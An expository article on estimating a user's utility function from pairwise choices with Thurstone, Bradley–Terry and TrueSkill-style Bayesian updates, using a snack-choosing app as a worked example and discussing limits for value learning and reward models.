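# Inferring a user's utility function from pairwise choices with TrueSkill-style updating, and its limits as value learning

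## Utilities, choices and the aim of value learning

Preference learning is the statistical problem of estimating how much a person values things from the choices they make. One method uses the arithmetic of TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research built to rate video-game players from their match results. Options such as snacks, films or job offers replace the players, and a choice between two options replaces a match. AI safety researchers study problems of this kind as value learning, because a system that acts for people needs an estimate of what they want, and nobody has managed to write that down as a formula.

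Suppose an app offers a user an apple and a chocolate bar every afternoon, and over ten afternoons the user takes the apple eight times and the chocolate twice. The app's designer seems safe in predicting that, if nothing about the situation changes, the user will probably take the apple more often than not. Concluding that the user values the apple more requires a further inference, and estimating how much more requires another. Ten afternoons of choices can hardly settle whether the user would, on reflection, be glad of a life with that many apples in it.

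### Preferences and utility functions

A preference relation records, for any two items, whether a person ranks the first above the second. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) gives two conditions that a strict preference must meet. It must be asymmetric, so a user who prefers the apple to the chocolate cannot also prefer the chocolate to the apple. It must also be negatively transitive, so if the user prefers the apple to a bag of crisps, the chocolate must rank below the apple or above the crisps (or both).

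A utility function can represent a preference relation over a finite set of items if and only if the relation meets both conditions. The function u gives every item a number, with u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. So far the numbers show only the order of the items, so utilities of 2 for the apple and 1 for the chocolate describe the same preference as 900 and 1.

The word "preference" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and much confusion about value learning comes from mixing them up. A user's true preferences are what the user actually values. Stated preferences are what the user says when asked ("I'd rather have fruit"). Revealed choices are what the user took from the options on offer. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) make the same distinction in economists' terms. Revealed preferences are "tastes that rationalize an economic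 agent's observed actions", while normative preferences represent the agent's actual interests. Beshears and colleagues observe that economists nearly always assume that the two coincide.

People's choices often differ from their real interests. Beshears and colleagues name five conditions that cause the two to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Most of these can occur in a snack app. Chocolate may be the preselected option, a poster for it may hang by the user's desk, or the user may order apples for next week but choose chocolate for today. Asking users what they want doesn't solve the problem, because people also misreport their preferences. Beshears and colleagues treat reported preferences as one of six approaches to identifying a person's real interests, to be used alongside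 the others.

The dominant reading in economics and psychology now treats a preference as a state of mind that ranks options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Value learning needs something like this reading, because its target must be something that a user's choices can fail to reflect. The economist Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 that theorists drop the mental notion of preference and work with choices alone. On that view, an accurate account of what the user picks leaves nothing further to find out, and value learning is only prediction. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the same entry.

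### Random utility

If every pick over the ten afternoons expresses a preference, the user prefers the apple to the chocolate and the chocolate to the apple. This violates asymmetry, so no utility function fits the choices. Benavoli lists several ways this can happen. The two items may be too close for the person to tell apart. The person's valuation may contain random error, which is what TrueSkill-style methods assume. Or the person may have more than one utility function, like someone who wants the house cool for exercise and warm for resting.

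The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who worked in 1927 with handwriting specimens, lifted weights and shades of grey. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions gives different verdicts. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he spaced his scale so that the fluctuations would follow a normal curve. His scales measured perceived qualities such as excellence or weight. Economists later applied the idea to utility, and now call the approach random utility maximisation. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls how he made choice theory usable on real data, and credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce.

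Applied to snacks, it works like this. At the moment of choice the user's valuation of the apple is u(A) plus an error, and the valuation of the chocolate is u(B) plus a separate error. Both errors are Gaussian with mean zero and variance β², the choice noise. The user takes whichever valuation happens to be higher. The difference between the two valuations is then also Gaussian, with mean u(A) − u(B) and variance β² + β² = 2β², and the user takes the apple whenever that difference comes out positive:

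P(A chosen over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √(2β²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If β = 1 and the apple's utility exceeds the chocolate's by 1.19, dividing the difference by √2 gives 0.84, and Φ(0.84) is 0.80. The model therefore predicts that the user will choose the apple on eight afternoons in ten.

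The error term allows for the user's inconsistency and also makes it possible to estimate how much more the user values one snack than the other. If the user always chose the same snack, their choices would show only which one they prefer. But when they choose A over B at a steady rate, that rate also indicates the size of u(A) − u(B) in units of β, with 99 per cent implying a larger gap than 80 per cent. This estimate depends entirely on the assumption about the noise, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

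Thurstone set out five versions of his law, from the most general to the most convenient. The formula above corresponds to the last, Case V, in which every item has the same amount of noise and the errors are uncorrelated. He thought it fit for "rather coarse scaling". He also pointed out that the second condition can fail, as when an observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. A hungry user does the same with snacks. The shared part of the error cancels when the user compares the two, so the variance of the difference is less than 2β². With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it falls to β², and the same eight picks in ten imply a gap of 0.84 instead of the 1.19 that Case V gives.

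The main rival to the Gaussian curve is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found it in 1928 while working on chess. Each item has a positive strength π, and

P(A chosen over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))), where u = log π.

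If the apple has strength 4 and the chocolate strength 1, the user takes the apple with probability 4/5, and the utility gap is log 4, or about 1.39. This differs from Thurstone's 1.19 because the two models measure utility in different units of noise. The logistic curve also follows from a random-utility model in which the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a Gaussian.

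The choice between the two models usually matters little. Suppose the user also takes the chocolate over the crisps 80 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, so the apple should beat the crisps at 16 to 1, or 94.1 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model adds the two utility gaps and gives 95.4 per cent. That difference is too small for a snack app to detect, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. The predictions differ proportionally more in the tails. If the user takes the crisps over a fourth snack 80 per cent of the time, the chance of taking that snack over the apple is about 1.5 per cent under the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve and 0.6 per cent under Thurstone's Gaussian one. A very surprising choice is therefore stronger evidence against the current estimate under Thurstone's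 model.

### From choices back to utilities

Thurstone's formula and Bradley and Terry's both calculate the probability of a choice from the utilities. The app has to infer the utilities from the choices, which it can do with Bayes' rule. The prior is the system's belief about the utilities before it observes a choice. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice under the choice model, for each possible setting of the utilities. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, the system's belief after the choice.

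Suppose, artificially, that there are only two hypotheses: the user favours the apple by a gap that gives an 80 per cent chance of picking it, or favours the chocolate by the same gap. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. One apple pick has likelihood 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, so the posterior for the first is 0.8. Each apple pick multiplies the odds that the user favours the apple by four, and each chocolate pick divides them by four. After ten afternoons with eight apple picks and two chocolate picks, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, that the user favours the apple.

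That is far too confident for ten snacks, mostly because the prior ruled out a user who is nearly indifferent. If the prior treats every long-run rate of apple-picking from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the same ten picks give odds of about 30 to 1 that the rate exceeds 50 per cent. The calculation also counts each afternoon's pick as an independent piece of evidence, but a user who chose once and then stuck to a habit has supplied rather fewer than ten.

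### Items in the place of players

In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel use the same equation with players' skills in place of utilities. Each player has a skill s, and their performance in a game is Gaussian around that skill with variance β². The better performance wins, so player 1 beats player 2 with probability Φ((s₁ − s₂)/(√2 β)). They identify this as Thurstone's Case V and note that the logistic version, which most implementations of the Elo chess rating use, is Bradley–Terry.

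TrueSkill's terms apply almost directly to choices between items. An item is a player, a choice is a match, the chosen item is the winner, and utility is skill. TrueSkill's belief about each player is a Gaussian with a mean μ and a variance σ², which can equally represent a belief about how much a user values a snack. On the scale that Herbrich and colleagues describe for Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, a new player starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, and β is half that standard deviation. A lead of five points then gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, so the apple leads the chocolate by about five points on this scale. TrueSkill declares a draw when two performances fall within a small margin of each other, just as a user might have no clear preference between two snacks that are nearly as good.

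Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* make the same identification, giving each item a single number in a Bradley–Terry model and calling it the item's "strength" or "utility". However, a player has one skill against all opponents, while a snack has a separate utility for each user, so a system that serves a thousand users needs a thousand sets of ratings or some way to share information between them.

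Developers of language models use the logistic version on a large scale. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, that gives each response a score r. They fit it by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood, in which the chosen response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))). Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his 2026 course, says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings in this form. The score is effectively a utility, which makes Lambert uneasy because one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length together, and the preferences behind it can drift while the annotators are still labelling.

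### What value learning asks for

A rating system only needs to predict who will win, since skill at a game is more or less the tendency to win it. But unless preferences are just patterns of choice, as in Samuelson's revealed preference approach, a user's choices are only evidence of what the user values, and a system could predict them very well while being wrong about those values.

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) describes a larger aim, which is to learn a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a system better than people at pursuing it could leave them better off than they would have made themselves. Much of the work that infers goals from behaviour is instead meant for imitation, and a perfect imitator can at best match the person it copies. Shah doubts that ambitious value learning is achievable, or even the right thing to aim for. His main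 reason, given in the discussion below the essay, is that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do.

The snack app already contains such a model, though a crude one. An imitator of this user would serve chocolate on two afternoons in ten. A system that maximised the fitted utility would serve the apple every day, because Thurstone's formula treats both chocolate choices as random slips. This makes the user better off if they were slips, but takes away something the user values if they like an occasional change. The tally of eight to two is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

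## The TrueSkill update after one choice

TrueSkill stores a mean and a variance for each snack, rather than the tally of eight apples to two chocolates, and revises all four numbers after each choice. Herbrich and colleagues designed the procedure for matches between any number of teams, which requires an iterative calculation, but for two items the update reduces to a few lines of arithmetic.

### From the choice to the new belief

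Before the choice, the system's belief about the apple's utility u(A) is a Gaussian with mean μA and variance σA². Its belief about the chocolate's utility u(B) is a Gaussian with mean μB and variance σB². TrueSkill treats the two beliefs as independent, so learning the apple's exact utility would not change the belief about the chocolate's. This is reasonable for two snacks the user has never compared.

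Let D be the user's valuation of the apple minus that of the chocolate at the moment of choice, including the random error of variance β² in each. From the system's point of view D is Gaussian with mean μA − μB and variance

c² = 2β² + σA² + σB²

The term 2β² comes from the user's inconsistency, and more data will not reduce it. The other two terms come from the system's uncertainty about the utilities, which shrinks as choices accumulate. The system predicts that the user will take the apple with probability Φ(t), where t = (μA − μB)/c. This is Thurstone's formula with c in place of √(2β²), and the larger denominator moves the prediction closer to 50 per cent. On the Xbox Live scale, a five-point lead gives the apple an 80 per cent chance only if the system knows both utilities exactly. If both snacks are new to the system, c is 13.2 instead of 5.9 and the prediction drops to 65 per cent.

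Now the user takes the apple. Under the choice model this shows that D was greater than zero, and it shows nothing else. The system therefore cuts away the part of the Gaussian that lies below zero and rescales the rest so that it again sums to one. What remains is a truncated Gaussian with

mean = μA − μB + c·V(t), variance = c²(1 − W(t))

where V(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and W(t) = V(t)(V(t) + t), and φ is the standard normal density.

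The system wants the utilities, though, and D also contains the user's momentary errors. It divides the change in D according to how much each component contributed to the variance. The apple's utility supplies σA² of the total c², so for each point by which D exceeds its expected value, the best estimate of u(A) goes up by σA²/c² of a point and the best estimate of u(B) goes down by σB²/c². The remaining share, 2β²/c², goes to the errors, and the system forgets it. Since the mean of D has risen by c·V(t), the means change as follows:

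μA becomes μA + (σA²/c)·V(t)

μB becomes μB − (σB²/c)·V(t)

The variances follow from the same reasoning. If the system could observe D exactly, the variance of u(A) would fall by σA⁴/c². It has learned only the sign of D, so the variance falls by a fraction W(t) of that amount:

σA² becomes σA²·(1 − (σA²/c²)·W(t))

σB² becomes σB²·(1 − (σB²/c²)·W(t))

If the user takes the chocolate instead, the two snacks swap places in all four formulas, and t becomes (μB − μA)/c.

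These are the exact mean and variance of each utility after the choice. The exact posterior for u(A) is not Gaussian, because the choice leaves it skewed. Keeping the exact posterior would soon become unwieldy, since every further choice multiplies in another factor. TrueSkill instead approximates it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a step known as moment matching, and uses that Gaussian as the prior for the next choice. Minka (2001), in *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference*, calls this one-pass scheme assumed-density filtering. Of all Gaussians, the matched one is closest to the exact posterior as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

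### One choice worked through

In this example, the user picks an apple over another snack. Both snacks are new and start with the Xbox Live settings of μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, with β = 25/6. The example doesn't allow for "no preference" or for tastes that change over time.

Each variance is 69.4 and β² is 17.4, so c² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6 and c = 13.18. The means are equal, so t = 0, V(0) = 0.798 and W(0) = 0.637. The step is (69.4/13.18) × 0.798 = 4.2 points. The apple's mean rises to 29.2 and the chocolate's falls to 20.8. The update multiplies each variance by 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so each σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

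After one choice, the two snacks' estimated utilities differ by 8.4 points, and the system would predict the apple for the next afternoon with probability 76 per cent. The update is this large because the prior sets σ to twice β, which assumes that users' tastes in snacks vary much more than their momentary whims. The update is far too large for a user who is nearly indifferent between the two snacks.

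The means move further when the choice is more surprising. When the user takes an item that the system strongly expected them to choose, with t = 2, V is only 0.06 and the means barely move. V rises to 0.80 at t = 0 and to 2.37 at t = −2, where the system had given the choice a probability of about 2 per cent. For still more surprising choices, V(t) approaches −t, which puts the new mean of D just above zero, barely far enough to fit the choice.

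W(t) also grows with surprise, from 0.11 at t = 2 to 0.89 at t = −2, so TrueSkill's variances fall after every choice and fall most after choices that contradict its estimates. This is odder, because a person whose expectations had just been upset might feel less sure of the user's tastes than before. The variances always fall because, under the Gaussian assumptions, W lies between 0 and 1. TrueSkill will therefore end up with low-variance estimates for every snack even if the user's choices make no sense under the model.

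Each item's step is also proportional to its own variance. Suppose the user has eaten so many apples that the apple's σ is down to 2, with its mean at 25, and the app adds dried mango with the default belief. If the user picks the mango, its mean rises by 5.3 points to 30.3, while the apple's falls by 0.3. The system already had plenty of evidence about the apple, so the update mostly revises its estimate of the mango.

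### Elo's fixed step

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised in 1959 and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970, stores one number per player and no variance. In its common logistic form, the chosen item gains K(1 − p) points and the rejected item loses the same amount, where K is a constant and p is the probability the system had assigned to that choice. Stanford's course slides derive this rule as a step of stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so each update moves the two ratings in the direction that makes the observed choice more probable. As in TrueSkill, a more surprising choice causes a larger update, but uncertainty doesn't affect its size, so the mango and the apple would move by equal amounts.

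With a chess-style K of 24, which Herbrich and colleagues used as their benchmark, Elo learns slowly at first. After the user picks the apple once over an equally rated snack, the two ratings are 24 points apart, on a scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo then gives a 53 per cent probability that the user will pick the apple the next afternoon, while TrueSkill gives 76 per cent. Exact Bayesian inference from TrueSkill's prior gives about 80 per cent, so TrueSkill is much closer to the right answer if that prior is right.

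Chess organisers have long dealt with this by hand, treating a rating as provisional for the first 20 games or so, or lowering K as a player's games accumulate. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, derive a family of rating rules from one approximate Bayesian filter. They get an Elo-type step when they hold the variance constant and drop the second-derivative term (W plays this role above). K then takes the place of the posterior variance, so lowering it for experienced players imitates the reduction in variance that TrueSkill makes automatically and separately for every item.

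Herbrich and colleagues compared the two systems on thousands of games from the Halo 2 beta test. In one-against-one games, the type closest to a choice between two snacks, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2 per cent of the time and TrueSkill 32.4 per cent. Each system then selected the 20 per cent of games it rated as most evenly matched, and the other system predicted the results. Elo got 40.6 per cent of TrueSkill's selection wrong, while TrueSkill got 30.8 per cent of Elo's wrong. So keeping a variance made the system much better at recognising even matches, though it barely changed average accuracy. In games between small teams, Elo's overall error was slightly lower than TrueSkill's.

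### When the user has no preference

If an app forces a user to choose between the apple and the chocolate, it records a preference even when the user likes both equally. TrueSkill's draw margin, ε ≥ 0, lets the app accept "no preference" as a third answer. The user takes the apple if D is greater than ε, takes the chocolate if D is less than −ε, and otherwise reports no preference.

The designer can set ε from the share p of "no preference" answers to be expected between two snacks of equal utility:

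p = 2Φ(ε/(√2·β)) − 1

With β = 25/6 and p = 10 per cent, ε is about 0.74 points. Herbrich and colleagues set their ε from the fraction of games that ended in draws.

A definite choice now shows that D exceeded ε, so the system uses t − ε/c in place of t in V and W. This makes each choice slightly stronger evidence, since the user could have declined to choose. In the worked example, the first apple pick now moves the means to 29.4 and 20.6 instead of 29.2 and 20.8.

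After a "no preference" answer, the system cuts away both tails of the Gaussian and keeps the strip between −ε and ε. Writing e for ε/c and Z for Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t), the probability of that strip, the correction functions become

V = (φ(e + t) − φ(e − t)) / Z

W = V² + ((e − t)·φ(e − t) + (e + t)·φ(e + t)) / Z

V is negative when the apple has the higher mean, so a tie lowers the apple's mean and raises the chocolate's. If the user picks the apple on Monday and has no preference on Tuesday, Tuesday's update moves the apple's mean from 29.4 to 26.1 and the chocolate's from 20.6 to 23.9. The apple's mean stays higher because random error could easily produce a near tie between two snacks whose utilities differ somewhat.

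Each σ falls to about 5.7 after the Tuesday answer of "no preference". It would have fallen only to about 6.0 if the user had picked the chocolate. "No preference" is more informative because it confines D to a strip less than 1.5 points wide, while a choice only places D on one side of zero. An app should therefore be careful about what it counts as "no preference". If a user taps it just to dismiss the question, the system treats a false answer as very strong evidence that D is close to zero.

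The margin also loosens an earlier condition on preferences. Benavoli's negative transitivity implies that a user who is indifferent between apple and crisps, and between crisps and chocolate, is also indifferent between apple and chocolate. This can fail with a margin of 0.74. If the user values apple, crisps and chocolate at 26, 25.5 and 25, neighbouring snacks differ by less than the margin, but apple and chocolate differ by 1. Herbrich and colleagues mention this in a footnote as an imperfection in their treatment of draws among three teams. For snacks it seems quite realistic, since people often miss two small differences but notice their sum.

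### The same choices in another order

In the example without a margin, the means after the first choice are 29.2 and 20.8, and both σ are 7.19. On the second afternoon the user takes the chocolate. Each snack has now been chosen once, and both started with the same prior, so exact Bayesian inference would return both means to 25.

TrueSkill's result depends on the order of the two choices. For the second choice, c is 11.76, and t = −8.41/11.76 = −0.715, which is negative because the chocolate was expected to lose. This gives V = 1.30 and W = 0.76. Each mean moves by (51.8/11.76) × 1.30 = 5.7 points, more than the 4.2 of the day before. The apple drops to 23.5 and the chocolate rises to 26.5, both with σ = 6.08. The chocolate leads by 3.1 points only because it was chosen second, and in the reverse order the apple would lead by the same amount.

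Most of this comes from treating the beliefs as independent. After the first choice, the two utilities have a correlation of about 0.34 in the exact posterior. The user took the apple, so if the apple is worth less than expected, the chocolate probably is too. TrueSkill has the right variance for each snack but ignores the covariance, so it gives their difference a standard deviation of 10.2 points when the correct figure is 8.3. An estimate that is too uncertain moves too far when new evidence arrives. If the system keeps the covariance, the second choice leaves the chocolate ahead by 0.9 instead of 3.1. The remaining 0.9 comes from moment matching, which replaced a lopsided curve with a symmetric one after the first choice.

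The effect can become serious with more choices. The table shows the apple's mean minus the chocolate's under the same settings, for the two-day sequence and for two arrangements of the ten afternoons.

| Choices, in order | Independent beliefs (TrueSkill) | Covariance kept | Exact inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, then chocolate | −3.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Eight apples, then two chocolates | −0.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
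| Two chocolates, then eight apples | 12.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

If a user chooses the apple four times as often as the chocolate, but the two chocolate choices come last, TrueSkill ends with the chocolate slightly ahead. If those two choices come first, TrueSkill overstates the apple's lead by a factor of two and a half.

The model behind these figures assumes that the utilities never change, so the order of the choices carries no information, and this effect can't be excused as sensible attention to recent behaviour. In *Allowing the skills to vary*, a textbook chapter on TrueSkill, Winn calls it a common misconception that updating online lets the skill itself change. Only the system's uncertainty about a fixed skill changes, unless the designer adds a separate term for drift.

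Rating systems discard the covariance for practical reasons. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) describes a closely related method that keeps only the two players' means and variances after each match. Xbox Live had over two million subscribers in 2005, and a full covariance matrix for them would contain about two trillion distinct entries. Szczecinski and Tihon add that with correlated skills, a match changes the ratings of players who took no part in it, which they find slightly counter-intuitive. These objections matter little for one user's snacks. A covariance matrix for fifty snacks has only 1,275 distinct entries, and it is useful for a choice to change the estimates for other items. If the user preferred crisps to the apple yesterday and takes the apple over the chocolate today, the estimate for crisps should rise a little, but TrueSkill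 with independent beliefs leaves it unchanged.

Choosing between the same two snacks every afternoon is also close to the worst case for the independence assumption. A gamer plays many opponents, so the gamer's skill estimate is less correlated with any one opponent's, and the errors from assuming independence have more chance to cancel.

The other remedy is to go back over the choices. Minka identifies sensitivity to order as a general weakness of assumed-density filtering, because information discarded early may matter later. His alternative, expectation propagation, makes several passes through the choices, typically four or five, and uses the later choices to refine the approximations made for the earlier ones. Once it has converged, the result no longer depends on order. After one choice of apple and one of chocolate, it rates the two equally, as it should. The system must store the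 choices, which is easy for a snack app.

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines the one-pass update with a later refit to give numerical scores to the emotions in about 2,100 video clips. People compared two clips at a time on a single quality, such as how positive the emotion was, and answered that one was higher or that the two were similar. After each of the 35,639 judgements, a TrueSkill update with a draw margin revised the two clips' scores, which helped the software decide which clips to show next. The published scores came from periodically refitting all the judgements at once, with less weight given to unreliable raters. In a check on one quality, the refitted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with scores from conventional ratings.

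Gao and colleagues also tested how much the refit contributed, using a committee of five AI models in place of the human raters. When TrueSkill both selected the pairs and produced the final scores, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74. Refitting the scores while still selecting pairs with TrueSkill gave 0.73, and adding other kinds of pair raised it to 0.76. With a large collection of clips, then, the one-pass update ranked them almost as well as the refit. However, the test covered only one quality, and rank correlation does not measure errors in the size of the gaps, where the order effect causes much of its error. Gao and colleagues kept the refit for human raters mainly because standard TrueSkill does not estimate how reliable an individual answer is.

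## How item features enter the update

An app that offers 500 snacks cannot learn a separate rating for each one. Herbrich and colleagues point out that encoding a ranking of n players takes on the order of n log n bits, and a choice between two items supplies at most one bit. A full ranking of 500 snacks therefore needs at least 3,768 choices, even if the user never makes a mistake. At one choice per afternoon, that would take more than ten years. Finding only the user's favourite takes 499 choices. Earlier choices also give no information about the rating of a newly added snack.

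Keeping the covariance between ratings helps a little, because a choice can then change the estimates of items it did not involve. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, give an example in which an evaluator prefers A to B and C to D, and then B to C. If each utility starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 1, the estimates for A and D are 0.40 and −0.40 after the first two choices. The third choice, which involves neither item, moves them to 0.49 and −0.49.

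These covariances exist only between items that earlier choices have linked, though. Most of the 500 snacks have never appeared in a choice, so they have no covariance with other snacks and their estimates stay at the prior.

### Utility as a weighted sum

The usual remedy is to describe every item by a list of numbers, its feature vector x, and to assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum of them:

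u(x) = θ·x

The weight vector θ holds the value the user places on each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the app records two features, sweetness and crunch. Chocolate is (1, 0), crisps are (0, 1), an apple is (1, 1) and a soft bread roll is (0, 0). The apple's utility is then the weight on sweetness plus the weight on crunch. The system stores a belief about the two weights, which implies a belief about the utility of every snack in the catalogue, including snacks the user has never seen.

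The number of choices needed now depends on the number of features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that learning a linear utility function over d features to within ε takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, even if the user answers without error. This minimum is proportional to the number of features and does not depend on the number of snacks. A user who makes mistakes will need more comparisons.

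Using features requires the strong assumption that two snacks with the same features have the same utility. If the user cares about something that the features leave out, θ won't capture it, however many choices the user makes.

Much of the work on eliciting linear utilities assumes that the user never makes mistakes. For example, the method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) keeps the set of all utility functions that agree with the answers so far, and each new answer removes part of the set. If a user chose the apple on eight afternoons and the chocolate on two, only functions that rate the two snacks equally would remain, even though the user usually chose the apple. A Gaussian belief can handle these choices because a surprising choice shifts the belief without ruling out any utility function.

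### The update for the weights

Before a choice, the prior over θ is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The vector μ lists the expected weight of each feature. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, and the off-diagonal entries hold the covariances between weights.

Let δ = x(chosen) − x(rejected), the feature vector of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The user's noisy valuation of the chosen item exceeds that of the rejected one by D, which equals θ·δ plus an error of variance 2β². From the system's point of view D is Gaussian with mean μ·δ and variance

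c² = δᵀΣδ + 2β²

The expression δᵀΣδ is the variance of θ·δ. It is the sum, over every ordered pair of features, of the two entries of δ multiplied by the covariance of the two weights. When a feature is paired with itself, that covariance is the variance of its weight. Before the update, the system gave this choice the probability Φ(t), where t = μ·δ/c.

As with separate ratings, the choice reveals only that D was greater than zero. The mean of D therefore rises by c·V(t), and its variance shrinks from c² to c²(1 − W(t)). The remaining step is to pass this change on to the weights. The vector Σδ holds the covariance of each weight with D. If D came out one point higher than expected, the best estimate of θ would move by Σδ/c², and if the system could observe D exactly, Σ would fall by ΣδδᵀΣ/c². It knows only the sign of D, so it uses the average rise c·V(t) in the first expression and takes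 the fraction W(t) of the second:

μ becomes μ + (Σδ/c)·V(t)

Σ becomes Σ − (W(t)/c²)·ΣδδᵀΣ

Separate ratings are the special case in which each snack has a single feature that no other snack has. The vector δ then contains 1 for the chosen snack, −1 for the rejected snack and 0 everywhere else. Szczecinski and Tihon describe ordinary matches with a vector of this form. If Σ is diagonal, the formula for μ becomes the two TrueSkill steps for the chosen and the rejected snack.

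For any other item, with features x, the estimated utility μ·x changes by (xᵀΣδ/c)·V(t). Here xᵀΣδ is the covariance between that item's utility and D, so the estimate changes if the item resembles one of the two the user just chose between. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) derives an update with the same parts for a linear utility over predicted outcomes, which suggests that this calculation has become standard.

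### One choice between chocolate and crisps

Suppose the system starts with mean 0 and variance 1 for both weights, no covariance, and β² = 1. The user chooses the chocolate over the crisps, so δ = (1, −1). Then c² = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, c = 2 and t = 0, which gives V = 0.798 and W = 0.637.

The mean of θ moves from (0, 0) to about (0.40, −0.40), so the estimated weight on sweetness rises and the weight on crunch falls by the same amount. Each variance falls from 1 to 0.84. The covariance between the two weights rises from 0 to 0.16, for the same reason that a choice between two items correlates their ratings when each item is rated separately.

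The update also changes the system's predictions about snacks the user has never seen, such as dried mango, with features (0.8, 0.1), and pretzels, with features (0.1, 0.9). Before the choice, the system gave each an even chance of being preferred to the other. Afterwards, it gives the mango a 64 per cent chance. It gives the chocolate a 67 per cent chance of winning again if the original choice is repeated, so most of what it learned from that choice carries over to the new snacks.

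The apple's estimated utility stays at 0 and its variance stays at 2, because the apple has sweetness and crunch in equal amounts and the choice showed only that one of these features is probably worth more than the other.

### Features that both items share

If two snacks are equally sweet, sweetness contributes zero to δ. It drops out of c² and t, so it doesn't affect the predicted choice. A user who picks an apple over a pear hasn't directly shown whether they like fruit. For the same reason, a feature that every snack in the catalogue has to the same degree will never enter a comparison. This is a version of Goldberger and Rudi's observation that comparisons contain no information about the average utility of the items.

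The weight on a shared feature can still change, because the step in μ is in the direction of Σδ, which can have non-zero entries where δ has zeros. Suppose the user has chosen the chocolate over the crisps and then chooses the chocolate over the bread roll. Neither the chocolate nor the bread roll is crunchy, so δ = (1, 0), but the first column of Σ is now (0.84, 0.16), and the weight on crunch rises by about a fifth as much as the weight on sweetness. This makes sense because the first choice suggested that crunch is worth less than sweetness, so if sweetness is worth more than the system thought, crunch could be too.

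### Attributes as members of a team

TrueSkill already contained most of what is needed to handle item features, because Microsoft designed it for teams. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, each with its own error of variance β², and when one team beats another, the system updates every member's skill estimate. Herbrich and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that feature vectors could replace single players, with web pages as their example.

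*Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Guo and Sanner, 2010) develops this idea for a system that questions a user before recommending a product. Each item has several attributes, such as a computer's manufacturer, processor and amount of memory, and each attribute has a fixed list of possible values. The user places a weight on every possible value, and an item's utility is the sum of the weights for the values it has. This is the linear model with 0-or-1 features. In TrueSkill's terms, each item is a team and its attribute values are the players.

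They used attributes mainly because a catalogue often holds more items than the system can reasonably ask about. They chose comparisons because people find them easier to answer than questions about numerical utilities or gambles. They kept TrueSkill's draw margin so that a user can answer "no preference".

No gamer plays for both sides of a match, but two computers may have the same processor, and two items can share all but one of their attribute values. A shared value creates a loop in the diagram of variables that TrueSkill uses to organise its calculation, and TrueSkill's message-passing scheme is exact (apart from the moment matching) only without loops. Guo and Sanner avoid the problem by cancelling the shared values. If the two items have valuations v₁ + v₂ and v₂ + v₄, the difference is v₁ − v₄, so the system can leave the shared attribute out of the update.

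Guo and Sanner also keep the belief diagonal, storing a mean and a variance for each weight and no covariances. Suppose the items differ in k attributes. Then k weights belong only to the chosen item and k only to the rejected one, and

c² = 2kβ² + the sum of the variances of those 2k weights

The update depends on t, the expected difference divided by c. It raises the mean of each weight that belongs only to the chosen item by (σ²/c)·V(t), where σ² is that weight's variance, and lowers the mean of each weight that belongs only to the rejected item by the corresponding amount. It also multiplies each of the 2k variances by 1 − (σ²/c²)·W(t). A draw margin changes V and W as it does for separate ratings.

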